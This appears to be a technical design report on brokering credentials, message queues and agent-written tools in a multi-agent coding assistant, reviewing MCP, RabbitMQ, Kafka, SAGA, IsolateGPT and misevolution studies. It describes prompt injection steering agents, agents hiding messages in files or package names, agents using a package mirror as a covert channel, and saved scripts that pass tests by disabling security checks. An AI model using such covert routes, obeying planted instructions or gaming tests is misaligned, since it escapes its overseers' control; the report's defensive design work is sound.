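Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in about 160 lines of code and compared it with a common arrangement, in which every agent shares one broad bearer token and the model decides what to do with it. They generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every scenario with the shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

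They also tried 11 attacks on the broker's design, such as removing a restriction, using an expired token and delegating a token that the agent did not hold. All 11 failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, some random and others altered from real ones. On a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, and exchanging one token for another took about 5.4 microseconds.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the code. Their experiment did not use a live model, and they assumed that the broker was sound and that nobody could fake an agent's identity. A stolen token worked when they let an attacker present the victim's identity.

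The average of 1.5 is low largely because the delegated tasks were small. If the broker works correctly, a sub-agent with permission for one or two actions can reach only those actions. The result shows that the code enforced the permissions it received, and that adding more tools to the environment did not widen them. The test did not measure whether anyone could predict a real task's needs so exactly.

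The forgery result is also unsurprising, since guessing a valid HMAC code is practically impossible. The speed is encouraging, but the measurement excludes the time it takes to send a request to a broker on another machine or to have a person approve an unusual one.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker also stopped confused deputies. It could do this only when the misuse fell outside the agent's narrowed permission, because a hijacked agent can still do anything its token allows, as they acknowledge.

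### Misuse of a valid key

A company can issue every token correctly and still let an attacker use the permissions those tokens grant. In Help Net Security's interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat of the security vendor Token Security gives an example from customer support. A stranger files a ticket claiming to be locked out of an administrator account and includes the account number. One agent reads the ticket and passes the number to a second agent, whose job is to reset passwords. It resets the password, although nobody has checked that the stranger owns the account.

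The company could prevent this by issuing a token that works only for one customer's account, and by identifying that account from the customer's verified login instead of the ticket. A shorter expiry time or attaching the secret later would not help, because the second agent's job is to reset passwords. The fix applies a distinction made by Surapani and colleagues, who ask whether the right person has authorised a specific action, and not just whether the agent has a credential.

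That fix does not work when the agent needs both the sensitive data and a way to send information out. For example, the builder needs the restricted library, but it could then copy the library's code into the name of an invented package. Silverlock proposes removing the agent's ways of sending information out when it reads something sensitive. The harness withholds the data from the model until every part of the system has applied the new restrictions. No one can lift these restrictions for the rest of the task.

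In his example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It starts with permission to open support cases with the payment company as well. The report is sensitive, so the harness removes that permission before passing it to the model. One of the ledgers contains a hostile instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, and the harness blocks the attempt. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and some totals in a fixed format with no free text.

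Silverlock presents this as a design and gives no test results. He acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, a summary format that allows too much, or a route the system does not cover. For the assistant, the equivalent would be that once the builder has read private code, the mirror rejects any package name not already on the task's list. The restriction would have to cover the planner and the reader too, or the builder could pass the code to one of them.

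An agent that serves several people can leak information between them without misusing a key, a problem that, according to Silverlock, nobody has fully solved. Suppose the engineer can see the restricted library and a contractor cannot. If the assistant uses the library to answer the engineer and then repeats the answer to the contractor, it has leaked information. The safest course is a separate session for each person, but the assistant then loses the shared history that made it useful to the team.

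### What the Model Context Protocol covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Its software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision released on 28 July 2026, sets the rules for credentials.

These rules are optional and apply only to tool servers that an agent reaches over HTTP, the protocol used by websites. A server that runs on the agent's own machine and exchanges text with it directly should get its credentials from its environment, such as an operating system setting. The protections below do not apply to that kind of server.

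If a server uses the rules, the client (the program that connects the agent to it) first sends a request without a token. The server refuses the request and sends back details of where to get a token and, ideally, which permissions the client needs. The user approves the request in a browser, and the client receives an OAuth token. The client must name the tool server when it asks for the token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. If the server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token rather than pass on the client's. A malicious tool server therefore cannot use the token it receives to access another server.

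The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them. A client may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent that can read a refresh token can therefore keep its access after each access token expires. In the screenshot test, Claude displayed a refresh token. The broker should keep refresh tokens where no agent can read them.

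The rules on permissions are only partly consistent with least privilege. Clients should request only the permissions they need, but if the server does not specify which those are, they should request every permission it lists. When a task needs an additional permission, the client should request a new token that includes the old permissions too. This prevents earlier operations from failing, but over a long session the agent accumulates permissions, including some it no longer needs. Silverlock's design sets a fixed limit on accumulated permissions at the start of the task.

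MCP defines no rules for individual tools or the values an agent gives them, so teams have to add their own. Dantuluri and Sundi also point out that MCP does not narrow a token when one agent delegates to another, or record the delegation chain. The July revision was not meant to fill these gaps. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision clarifies how existing OAuth practices apply to agents and introduces no fundamentally new concepts.

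Many servers do not follow even the existing rules. In a survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 tool servers on the internet let anyone use their tools without logging in. All 119 of the OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw in how they established identity.

### Who may register a new client

A client needs an identifier before it can ask for a token. Obtaining one is a creation right, because it brings a new identity into existence. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways to get one:

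- A person registers the client in advance and gives it the identifier.
- The client publishes a short description of itself at a secure web address and uses that address as its identifier. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, downloads the description and checks it. The specification recommends this when the client and server have no earlier relationship.
- The client registers itself directly with the authorization server, without involving a user. The specification discourages this for new systems but still allows it for older ones.

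An agent that can publish a file on the web can therefore create a client, unless the authorization server is more selective. The new client has no access yet, and a user would normally have to approve its first request. But the approval page shows a name supplied by the client. The server must also show the address that will receive the user's approval, which helps only if the user recognises it. If that address is on the user's machine, the client's description alone cannot prove which program is using it, so the server should display an additional warning.

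The download also gives the agent some control over the authorization server, because the agent chooses which address the server visits. An agent without internet access might use the server to reach an outside site, as OpenAI's agents did with their package server. The specification tells developers to consider the risk.

An authorization server may restrict the web domains from which it accepts client descriptions. The software team should turn off self-registration and accept only clients that a person has registered or that are described on one company domain where agents cannot publish. If the builder can edit the company's documentation website, that site should not be on an approved domain.

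### Agents that open accounts

Some companies now let agents open accounts through an intermediary. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that an agent could create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain and receive an API token for publishing a website. The service runs through Stripe Projects, an open beta from the payments company Stripe. Stripe also lists other providers, including the database company Neon and the analytics company PostHog.

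The user signs in to Stripe. The agent then chooses a service from a catalogue, and Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the user has to approve the agent's access to it. If not, Cloudflare creates an account automatically. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms of service, but no other human step is necessary unless something is missing, such as a payment method.

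Stripe uses the second of the two designs above for payment. It attaches a payment token to the request after the agent has made it, so the agent never sees the card number. The new account's API token follows the first design, because Stripe's software stores it where the agent can use it. An agent like the one that filled in the pie form could reveal the API token, but not the card number.

By default, Stripe limits spending to $100 a month per provider, but the user can raise the limit. An agent could spend $500 a month across five providers. The limit also does not restrict what the agent can do with the account. An agent could publish private code on a cheap website or use a new domain as another place to leave messages. Cloudflare's announcement does not mention whether the API token expires or the account closes automatically.

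Cloudflare's approvals are also the wrong way round for controlling account creation. The company asks for specific consent before an agent uses an existing account, but not before creating a new one. That suits a customer who wants to publish a website quickly, but a security team would worry more about the new account, because it might exist without anyone in the customer's company knowing.

The assistant's agents are not allowed to open outside accounts. If the team needed to relax this rule, it could use its own broker instead of Stripe, since Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to fill that role. The broker could require the engineer's approval for each account, set one spending limit across all providers and keep the API token. It should register each account to a company email address so that the team can close it later.

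### Credentials left alive after use

Token Security found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it studied had never been used since their creation but still had working credentials. Of the actions these chatbots could take on outside services, 51% relied on fixed credentials written into the chatbots' settings. The company sells products for this problem, and its customers may not be typical. Apelblat's explanation is plausible, though: business users often create these chatbots as quick experiments, and nobody is responsible for removing their access. At OpenAI, key material left behind by earlier agents gave later ones administrator access.

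Access tokens stop working at their expiry date, but not everything obtained alongside them does. When the date-file task ends, the broker should also cancel any refresh tokens, remove any clients registered for the task and close any outside accounts opened for it. To do this, it must have recorded each one at creation, along with how to remove it. The builder may also have copied a key into a log or a test file, and cancelling the key is safer than trying to find every copy.

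The owner can misread the logs when deciding which permissions to add or remove. Silverlock warns that a permission that looks unused may be needed in a rare emergency, and that an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. In his design, changes to permissions apply only to future tasks.

Hartman also suggests leaving fake credentials among the real ones. No legitimate task uses them, so when an agent includes one in a request, the broker cancels all of that agent's credentials and alerts the security team. This could catch an agent that searches old files for credentials, but it would miss one that misuses only the credentials it received.

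After the task, the engineer can test the cleanup by trying to download the restricted library with the builder's old token. The test should run in the builder's own harness, because the mirror would reject a sender-constrained token sent from any other machine, even if nobody had cancelled it.

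## Create channels and queues through a broker

A queue connects two agents, unlike a key, which connects one agent to one service. Hostile text may have steered either agent, so the broker has to check whether the two should be connected, as well as checking the request itself. It also has to keep control of the queue for as long as anyone can use it.

### One queue from request to closure

At 9:20 the planner wants the reader to pass the thirty sample files to the builder, one at a time. The request goes through eight steps:

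1. The planner picks a queue type from the fixed list and states the purpose, the members and the duration: sample files, from reader to builder, until the date-file task ends.
2. The broker identifies the planner from its authenticated connection and checks that the task has not used up its quota of two queues.
3. It checks that the reader may send to the builder.
4. It tells the queue service to create the queue under a random name.
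5. It gives the reader's harness a capability to send and the builder's harness a capability to receive. The planner gets neither.
6. It limits the queue to 40 messages of up to 5 MB each, at no more than ten a minute.
7. It logs the sender, time and size of each message, and any message it refuses.
8. When the task ends, or at 17:20 if that comes first, it cancels both capabilities and has the queue service delete the queue with any leftover messages.

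The permission in step 3 covers only a queue from the reader to the builder. A queue in the other direction would give private code a route to the public through the reader's comments. The broker also has to consider other agents. If the builder could already write to a third agent, the new queue would connect the reader to that agent too. The designer can find such chains in advance by including every queue type on the fixed list in the reachability check.

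One-way queues between two agents are much easier to get right than group channels, where everyone can send and receive. For a group channel, the broker has to check every pair of members in both directions. That is n(n − 1) checks for n members, or six for three members and 90 for ten. If somebody joins later, the broker has to check the newcomer against every existing member and decide whether the newcomer may see older messages.

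This queue accepts only a report number, a sample file and an error code from a fixed list, which keeps strangers' prose out of the builder's jobs. The sample file still comes from a stranger, so the builder should run the library on it and look at the result without reading the file itself into its model.

### Permissions in RabbitMQ

RabbitMQ and Kafka are widely used programs that store and deliver messages. In the assistant, they would be the queue service, which carries out the broker's decisions, even though people often call them message brokers.

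RabbitMQ's *Authentication, Authorisation, Access Control* describes three permissions. Configure covers creating, deleting and altering things, write covers sending messages, and read covers retrieving them. A sender gives its message to an exchange, which forwards it to the queues connected to that exchange. For the sample files, the permissions would work like this:

| Action | Permission required | Who should hold it |
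|---|---|---|
| Create or delete the queue and its exchange | Configure on each | Broker |
| Connect the exchange to the queue | Write on the queue and read on the exchange | Broker |
| Send a sample | Write on the exchange | Reader |
| Take a sample | Read on the queue | Builder |
| Empty the queue | Read on the queue | Builder, since RabbitMQ does not separate this from taking messages |

Each permission is a pattern that covers every queue or exchange with a matching name. If the builder may read any queue whose name starts with "test-", an agent that can name its own queue could call it "test-notes" and gain a channel to the builder without anyone changing the builder's permissions. The broker should choose names for this reason, and because a name can itself carry a message. The broker should also set each agent's configure pattern to `^$`, which matches only an empty name, so the agent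 can't create anything.

Some features of RabbitMQ weaken this separation:

- A default exchange delivers each message to whichever queue the sender names. An agent with write permission there can send to every queue in the same virtual host, a section of the server with its own queues and permissions.
- An agent that connects through MQTT, a simpler messaging protocol, needs configure permission on a queue just to subscribe to messages. It therefore cannot receive without also being able to create.
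- RabbitMQ may remember the result of a permission check until the user reconnects. To remove one member from a queue that stays open, the broker has to disconnect that member as well as change its permissions.
- An administrator can give an account automatic access to every new virtual host. The guide's example is a monitoring account that can read all the queues.

The broker can contain most of these problems by giving each task its own virtual host, because RabbitMQ refuses connections to a virtual host from users who have no permissions on it. The broker should still give the reader a dedicated exchange and no access to the default one. The inventory should list the monitoring account as another reader of every queue.

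### Kafka topics that appear on first use

Kafka keeps messages in topics, which many receivers can read. According to Oracle's *Configuring Kafka ACLs*, an administrator can allow or deny reading, writing, creating and deleting separately, for one topic or for all topics whose names share a prefix. A plug-in called an authorizer enforces these rules. The administrator selects it in the server's configuration, according to Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs*, so an auditor should first check which authorizer the server uses, if any.

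A program can ask Kafka to create a topic and choose its settings. If automatic creation is on, Kafka also creates a topic when a program requests information about one that does not exist. *auto.create.topics.enable*, a reference page from the software vendor Conduktor, lists automatic creation as on by default in every version from 0.8.0 to 3.1. An agent that mistypes a topic name could therefore create a channel by accident, and a steered agent could do so deliberately.

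Kafka's create permission at least applies to both routes. When Apache Kafka's *KIP-277* was proposed, this permission covered the whole cluster (the group of servers that share the work), so anyone who could create one topic could create any topic. The proposal added a narrower permission for a single named topic and included it in the shortcut that administrators use to set up a sender. An administrator who used the shortcut to let the reader write to a topic would also let the reader create it.

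Apache Kafka's *KIP-755 Add new AUTO_CREATE ACL for auto topic creation*, a proposal marked as under discussion, would let a user create topics automatically with the server's default settings, but not request one with settings of the user's choice. An agent limited in this way could not choose how long a topic keeps its messages, for example, but it could still create any number of topics.

For the assistant, the team should turn off automatic creation and give only the broker permission to create topics. Both measures are useful because an upgrade could restore the default setting and a hurried administrator could use the shortcut, though either might be enough alone. The team can test both by logging in as the reader, asking about a topic with an invented name and then checking whether the topic exists.

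### How a component gains a connection

RabbitMQ and Kafka both use access lists, which record who may do what to each queue or topic. Anyone who can edit the list can invite anyone else by name. The object-capability model, a stricter form of the capability systems described earlier, has no such list. A component can gain a connection to another in only four ways:

- It has the connection when the system starts.
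- It creates the other component, and at first holds the only connection to it.
- Its own creator gives it the connection when creating it.
- A component that is already connected to both introduces them.

In the assistant, the planner starts with connections to the reader and the builder, which are not connected to each other. The planner asks the broker for a queue. The broker has the queue created, which gives it both ends, and then gives the reader access to the sending end and the builder access to the receiving end. Because the planner never holds either end, it cannot give anyone else access.

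The difference matters for agents because a name is only text, which a stranger can supply. An attacker could write in an issue report that "release-helper" needs to join the queue. If the planner could edit an access list, it could add that name without ever having dealt with release-helper. Under the object-capability rules, the planner would first need a connection to release-helper, which the text of a report cannot provide.

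An access list lets the engineer see who belongs to a queue and remove a member by deleting a line. In a pure capability system, a member can pass its end of the queue to any component it is connected to, and nobody has a full record of who holds it. The usual remedy is for the broker to give each member a separate forwarding program instead of the queue itself, so that it can switch off one forwarder without affecting the others.

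A team using RabbitMQ or Kafka can get much of the benefit by letting only the broker edit the lists and having it apply the introduction rule. The broker would reject a request for a queue unless the requester already had an approved connection to every proposed member.

The four rules also assume that the designer knows about every connection that exists at the start, including accidental ones such as the package mirror. OpenAI's agents built their message board on such a connection.

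### SAGA checks who may make contact

Two published designs show how a broker can control contact between agents. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that belong to different people, such as Alice's calendar agent arranging a meeting with Bob's. A central service called the Provider decides whether the two agents may talk. If it approves, they talk to each other directly.

Bob registers his agent with the Provider and uploads a contact policy and a batch of one-time keys. The policy might allow Alice's calendar agent 15 keys, other calendar agents at her company 10 each, and all other agents none. When Alice's agent asks to contact Bob's, the Provider checks the policy, deducts one key from her agent's allowance, and sends her agent that key and the address of Bob's agent.

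The agents then connect directly and derive a shared secret using Diffie-Hellman. Alice's agent has a long-term secret number a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a number that everyone knows. Bob's agent has a secret number b for this one-time key, which is gᵇ. Alice's agent raises gᵇ to the power a, Bob's raises gᵃ to the power b, and both get gᵃᵇ. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work out a or b from the published numbers. The Provider has seen gᵃ and gᵇ but cannot calculate the secret.

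Bob's agent uses the secret to encrypt an access token for Alice's agent. The token works only for Alice's agent and has an expiry time and a request limit. When it runs out, her agent needs another one-time key. With 15 keys and ten requests per token, her agent could send at most 150 requests before Bob had to extend its allowance.

The design trusts the Provider to follow the rules, although the Provider may try to learn who contacts whom. It also relies on an outside identity service to confirm that each user is human, since only people may register agents. An agent that copies itself therefore cannot register the copy, but it can share its keys with the copy.

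Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks, including a stolen token, an expired token and a forged identity. SAGA blocked seven. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long the agent could use the token and how many requests it could send. A reader steered by an issue report would also be a permitted sender with its own valid token, so SAGA could limit it only in the same ways. The tests show that the protocol's checks work, but not that the messages it lets through are safe.

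The checks add little delay. Each new token requires one trip to the Provider and about 7 milliseconds of calculation. If a trip takes 150 milliseconds and each token covers ten requests, the checks add about 1.6 seconds to 100 requests. If each token covers 50 requests, the delay falls to about 0.3 seconds, but a compromised agent can send more requests before its next check. In three trial tasks, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each, at most about 0.6% of the time the task took.

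Two of SAGA's designers have since questioned its central assumption that the Provider can be trusted. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports 16 attacks carried out from inside a compromised Provider. The Provider could give an agent extra one-time keys, admit users without checking that they were human, or falsely confirm that it had shut down a rogue agent. The strongest defence, which requires several copies of the Provider to agree on every operation, handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as SAGA. Versions that detect misconduct afterwards kept 85% to 95% of SAGA's speed.

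### IsolateGPT checks what passes between apps

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) puts a central hub between the third-party apps that one user's assistant can call. Each app runs in isolation with its own model, and every message between apps goes through the hub. Ordinary code relays the messages, and a model in the hub plans which apps each user request will need.

If the email app needs a file from the user's cloud drive, it asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file. It cannot contact the drive app directly and does not learn whether the user has one. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must follow, discards messages in the wrong format, and relays the rest with the user's consent. It identifies the apps to each other only by temporary labels, which also prevents an app from inventing a collaboration that the hub never set up. If a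 request does not fit the hub's plan, the user sees a warning.

This design assumes that the hub, including its model, can be trusted and that somebody has reviewed each app's message formats. It is meant to keep the damage from a hostile email from spreading to other apps, not to protect the email app itself.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. On a similar system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, always with a warning, and the rest failed. IsolateGPT would therefore have stopped most of the previously successful attacks even if the user had approved every request. How well it protects real users also depends on how often they heed the warnings. The experiment did not measure this, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Ji and colleagues' later comparison also found that few attacks succeeded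 against IsolateGPT.

IsolateGPT completed its test tasks as accurately as the system without isolation. About three-quarters of requests took less than 30% longer, but when apps had to work together, the average time rose from 25 to 49 seconds. These times exclude how long users would take to make decisions, because the testers approved every permission request automatically. In a sample of the tasks, the model fees were 1.85 times as high.

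Nearly all the extra time in the collaborative tasks went to planning and looking up stored information, both in the hub and in the apps. A broker that checks requests against a fixed list would avoid the planning in the hub. The assistant already has some of the remaining overhead because it runs a separate model for each agent.

### Should the broker be able to read the messages?

IsolateGPT's hub can read every message, while SAGA's Provider has no access to the messages agents exchange. A broker for the assistant could use either design, or carry encrypted messages that only the members can decrypt.

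Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard published in 2023, provides this kind of encryption for groups. The members share a secret that changes whenever a member joins or leaves, so a removed agent cannot read later messages and a new agent cannot read earlier ones. A delivery service forwards the messages but cannot decrypt them. A separate authentication service confirms which key belongs to which member.

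| What happens | Broker can read messages | Broker carries encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|
| The reader sends text where only an error code is allowed | The broker rejects it | The builder's harness has to reject it |
| An attacker takes over the broker | The attacker can read and alter messages | The attacker sees who sends, when and how much, and can delay or drop messages |
| Investigators need to know what agents said | The broker can keep copies | They need records from the members |

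The main reason to let a broker read messages is that it can then enforce rules about their content. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that fixed security rules work best where the system can see what an action means, and an encrypted message shows a broker little more than its size. Zhang and colleagues put a filter with fixed rules between their short-lived agents and outside services. The filter turns incoming text into a set format and checks outgoing replies for sensitive data. Other parts of their system learn from experience, but the filter does not, so a mistake in what those parts learn cannot loosen its rules.

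A broker that reads messages can filter only content it can interpret. Two steered agents could encode a conversation in a sample file, which would look to the broker like an ordinary damaged file. Inspection therefore works best on short messages in a strict format and much less well on files and free text.

The reason to encrypt messages is that they all pass through the broker, which makes it attractive to attackers. Laws and colleagues acknowledge that running several copies of the broker and requiring them to agree stops a compromised copy from changing decisions, but not from leaking what it can see. Encryption protects the contents of messages as long as the attacker does not also control the keys. In SAGA's test version, the authority that certified users' keys was part of the Provider. An attacker who took over both could probably issue false certificates and intercept new conversations.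 The team should therefore run the service that certifies keys separately from the broker.

The builder's harness can recover some of the lost filtering by decrypting each message and checking its format before the model sees it. But every harness then needs the same rules, and the team has to keep them all up to date.

The team can decide for each queue whether the broker reads the messages. The samples from the reader are already public, so the broker can read them with little risk, and checking their format protects the builder. If the team later needs a queue to carry private code between two builders, it should encrypt those messages and check them in the receiving harness. The broker would still decide who belongs to the queue, limit its size and rate, and close it on time, because none of that requires reading the messages. For either queue, the broker should log a short fingerprint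 of each message instead of the contents, since a full log would give an attacker a second copy of everything the agents had sent.

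## Admit tools that agents write

A shared tool passes code from one agent to another, whereas a queue passes data. The code runs on the receiving agent's data and possibly with that agent's permissions, so the broker has to check what the code does as well as who may use it.

In the date-file task, users have pasted crash logs into many of the public reports. The reader writes a 40-line script that takes a log and returns the library version, an error code and the line where the crash happened. The builder's tests produce logs in the same format, so the builder has a use for the script too. The queue between them accepts only report numbers, sample files and error codes, so the script has to go through the broker.

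### Running, saving and registering code

People use "making a tool" to mean three things. The first is running code once, as when the reader writes its script, runs it on one log in its sandbox and discards it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes checks a harness can add, such as validating the arguments before the run and cleaning up the output afterwards.

The second act is saving the code, often as a "skill", which can also include written instructions. The reader may run the script next week on a log unlike any it had seen when it wrote the code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says the safety problem starts here, because saving a lesson as a procedure can change its authority and scope. A stranger's report may have shaped the script, but a later run of the reader would find the script among its own files.

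The third act is registering the script so other agents can call it. The builder would see a name, a description and a list of inputs, but not the reports the reader was working from.

Under the allocation for the assistant, private scripts last until the run ends and only registration needs approval.

### What agents gain from writing tools

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, saved programs that worked and reused them later. Agents now routinely write tools during office and programming work. *CUAWright* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a workspace for saving files while it worked through OSWorld 2, a set of desktop computer tasks. The model saved at least one piece of code in 89 tasks (84.8%). To find medical records among the files on a desktop, for example, it wrote a tool that combined all the images into one picture and read them together.

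The agent created 776 such files and used 192 of them (24.7%) in more than one command. These counts don't measure how much the tools improved the agent's results. The low rate of reuse suggests that a team would gain little by registering everything an agent writes.

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a coding agent designed to write tools for the problem at hand, which need not work for anything else. Its developers found they had to ask the agent after each step whether a new tool would help, because otherwise it did not reliably write useful ones.

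Reusable tools are harder to get right. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could build tools from a general statement of what was needed, without a detailed specification. Small initial flaws led to steep drops in later task results. A new tool may also look reasonable alone and still make the whole collection harder to use, so *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) introduces a test that returns to an earlier job after the collection has changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, considers tool creation most valuable when it turns a one-off solution into something reusable, but warns that tools added without validation and documentation can make an agent more brittle.

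The case for letting agents write private scripts is therefore stronger than the case for letting them build up a shared collection.

### When saved tools become unsafe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what they call misevolution, in which agents become less safe as they improve themselves, even if nobody attacks them. In their experiment on tools, each agent received 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. The second could be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive containing a file path that made a careless tool write outside the folder. Each pair targeted a different kind of software weakness.

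Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged what the agents did in the second task. Across eight models, it rated an average of 65.5% of cases unsafe. The rates ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to 76% for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" as the general figure, but that is the result for the worst model.)

The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. Checking tools before admission would therefore have missed nearly half of the unsafe cases. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

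The researchers chose the tasks to expose weaknesses, so the 65.5% figure is not the failure rate of ordinary tools. With 25 cases per model, only five cases separate the best model from the worst. The main results also don't include a comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task, and those agents might have been just as careless. Gemini judged its own work, which is another weakness. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025.

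Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of them. When the researchers told that model to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69%. The instruction helped a lot, but the model would still have accepted more than 100 malicious samples.

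*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a design similar to that of the 2025 experiment, in which an agent saves a tool in one round and is given a sensitive task in the next. *SEABench* (2026) adds a comparison with unmodified agents, which the 2025 experiment lacked. Agents that had modified themselves failed safety tests in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), while unmodified agents failed in 833 of the same number of attempts (24%). These totals combine three kinds of self-modification, so they support the general concern about misevolution but do not isolate the effect of tools.

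An agent can also save a method that worked because it was unsafe, as *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) points out. For instance, the builder might write a script that gets a test to pass by switching off a security check, then save the script as a way to fix failing tests.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, calls tool acquisition in such systems effectively irreversible because each reuse spreads any flaw further. That seems too pessimistic if a broker records who may call each tool and can withdraw it. But withdrawing a tool does not undo the work it has already done, so the log should also show which results came from it.

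### Whose permission the tool should use

Surapani and colleagues observe that the agent choosing an action, the user who requested it, the program holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different parties. A shared tool adds its author to that list. The risk depends on how the team combines them:

| Author | Caller | Permission the tool runs with | What could go wrong |
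|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Builder | Builder's | A mistake damages the builder's own work |
| Builder | Reader | Builder's | A steered reader uses the tool to get private code |
| Reader | Builder | Reader's | Hidden code posts the builder's private logs in a public comment |
| Reader | Builder | Builder's | Hidden code copies or changes the private code |
| Reader | Builder | Tool server's | Every caller gains whatever access the server has |

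A tool that runs with its author's permissions can become a confused deputy, as the converter would if it ran with the builder's key. If it runs with all of the caller's permissions instead, the author's code can do anything the caller can. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) identifies this spread of ambient authority through tool calls as a recurring pattern.

The tool should instead run with the part of the caller's permission that it needs for the current task:

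tool's permission = caller's permission ∩ task's permission ∩ declared permission

The symbol ∩ means that the tool gets only the permissions found in all three sets. The builder can read private code, read its test logs and create branches. The log parser's declaration lists only permission to read one log file, so the parser can do nothing else. The formula does not include the author's permissions, so it doesn't matter that the reader can post comments.

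If a tool needs a credential, the broker should check the caller before attaching one. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends authorising every tool call using both the agent's identity and the context of the user who started the request. The agent's identity alone would not show whether the agent was working for the engineer or for a contractor with less access.

The parser also needs tests, because narrow permissions don't make its answers correct. If it returned the wrong error code, the builder might spend an hour fixing the wrong bug.

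### Eight steps to admit the log parser

| Step | What happens to the log parser | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The builder asks to use the reader's script on its own test logs | Code checks the builder's identity and quota, and a person judges whether the task needs the tool |
| Build in isolation | The broker copies the source into a clean sandbox with no network access or keys | Code |
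| Declare | The input is one log of up to 5 MB, and the output is a version number, an error code and a line number | Code checks the declaration against fixed limits, and a person judges whether it suits the purpose |
| Test | The broker runs the parser on ordinary and hostile logs | Code compares the results, but a person or another model chooses the cases |
| Review | The engineer sees the script, the declaration and the test results | The engineer, with warnings from another model if useful |
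| Sign | The broker signs a fingerprint of the approved version | Code |
| Register | The tool server offers the parser to the builder for this task | Code |
| Expire | The tool server removes the parser when the task ends | Code, unless the engineer decides to adopt it |

The builder already uses the converter, so the parser fills the builder's quota of two shared tools. The declaration limits the parser's output to three short fields. The full error message would be more informative, but it is much riskier because it might bring a stranger's text into the builder's model.

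The reader should not choose all the tests, because a steered reader could choose ones that a bad tool would pass. The team could keep a standard set of tests for tools that read files, including an empty log, a log with one extremely long line and a log that contains a file path or a command. The broker can also watch for attempts by the tool to open another file or use the network.

Microsoft recommends limiting each agent to a list of tools written in advance. A tool created during a task cannot be on that list, so the broker has to add it for the named caller and remove it when it expires. An adopted tool should move to the private code store, where the engineer maintains it like any other program.

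### How much evidence a reviewer needs

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested which evidence best distinguishes malicious tools from harmless ones. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, each a modified version of a real open-source tool with its description unchanged. Fixed logical rules then decided whether to reject each tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely. They added evidence in four stages:

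| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Also the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Also its effects in trial runs with imitation services | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Also its source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

Judging tools by their descriptions alone was no better than chance. Checking the source code exposed another malicious tool but also made two harmless ones look dangerous. One was a terminal controller, which legitimately runs commands and captures the screen. The rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, so even the best result would have created extra work for users.

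A language model that received the same facts also reached 88% at the third stage. When it received only descriptions, it gave warnings but rejected nothing. The evidence therefore seems to matter more than whether rules or a model make the decision, but with only 16 tools, each decision changes the result by about six percentage points. Because the malicious tools were deliberate attacks, the experiment also does not show how well the rules would catch an agent's mistakes, which were the problem in the misevolution tests.

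Source review should work better for the log parser than for a terminal controller. A parser has no reason to run commands or open network connections, so the broker can reject any script that includes code for either. The engineer then only has to check 40 lines for subtler problems.

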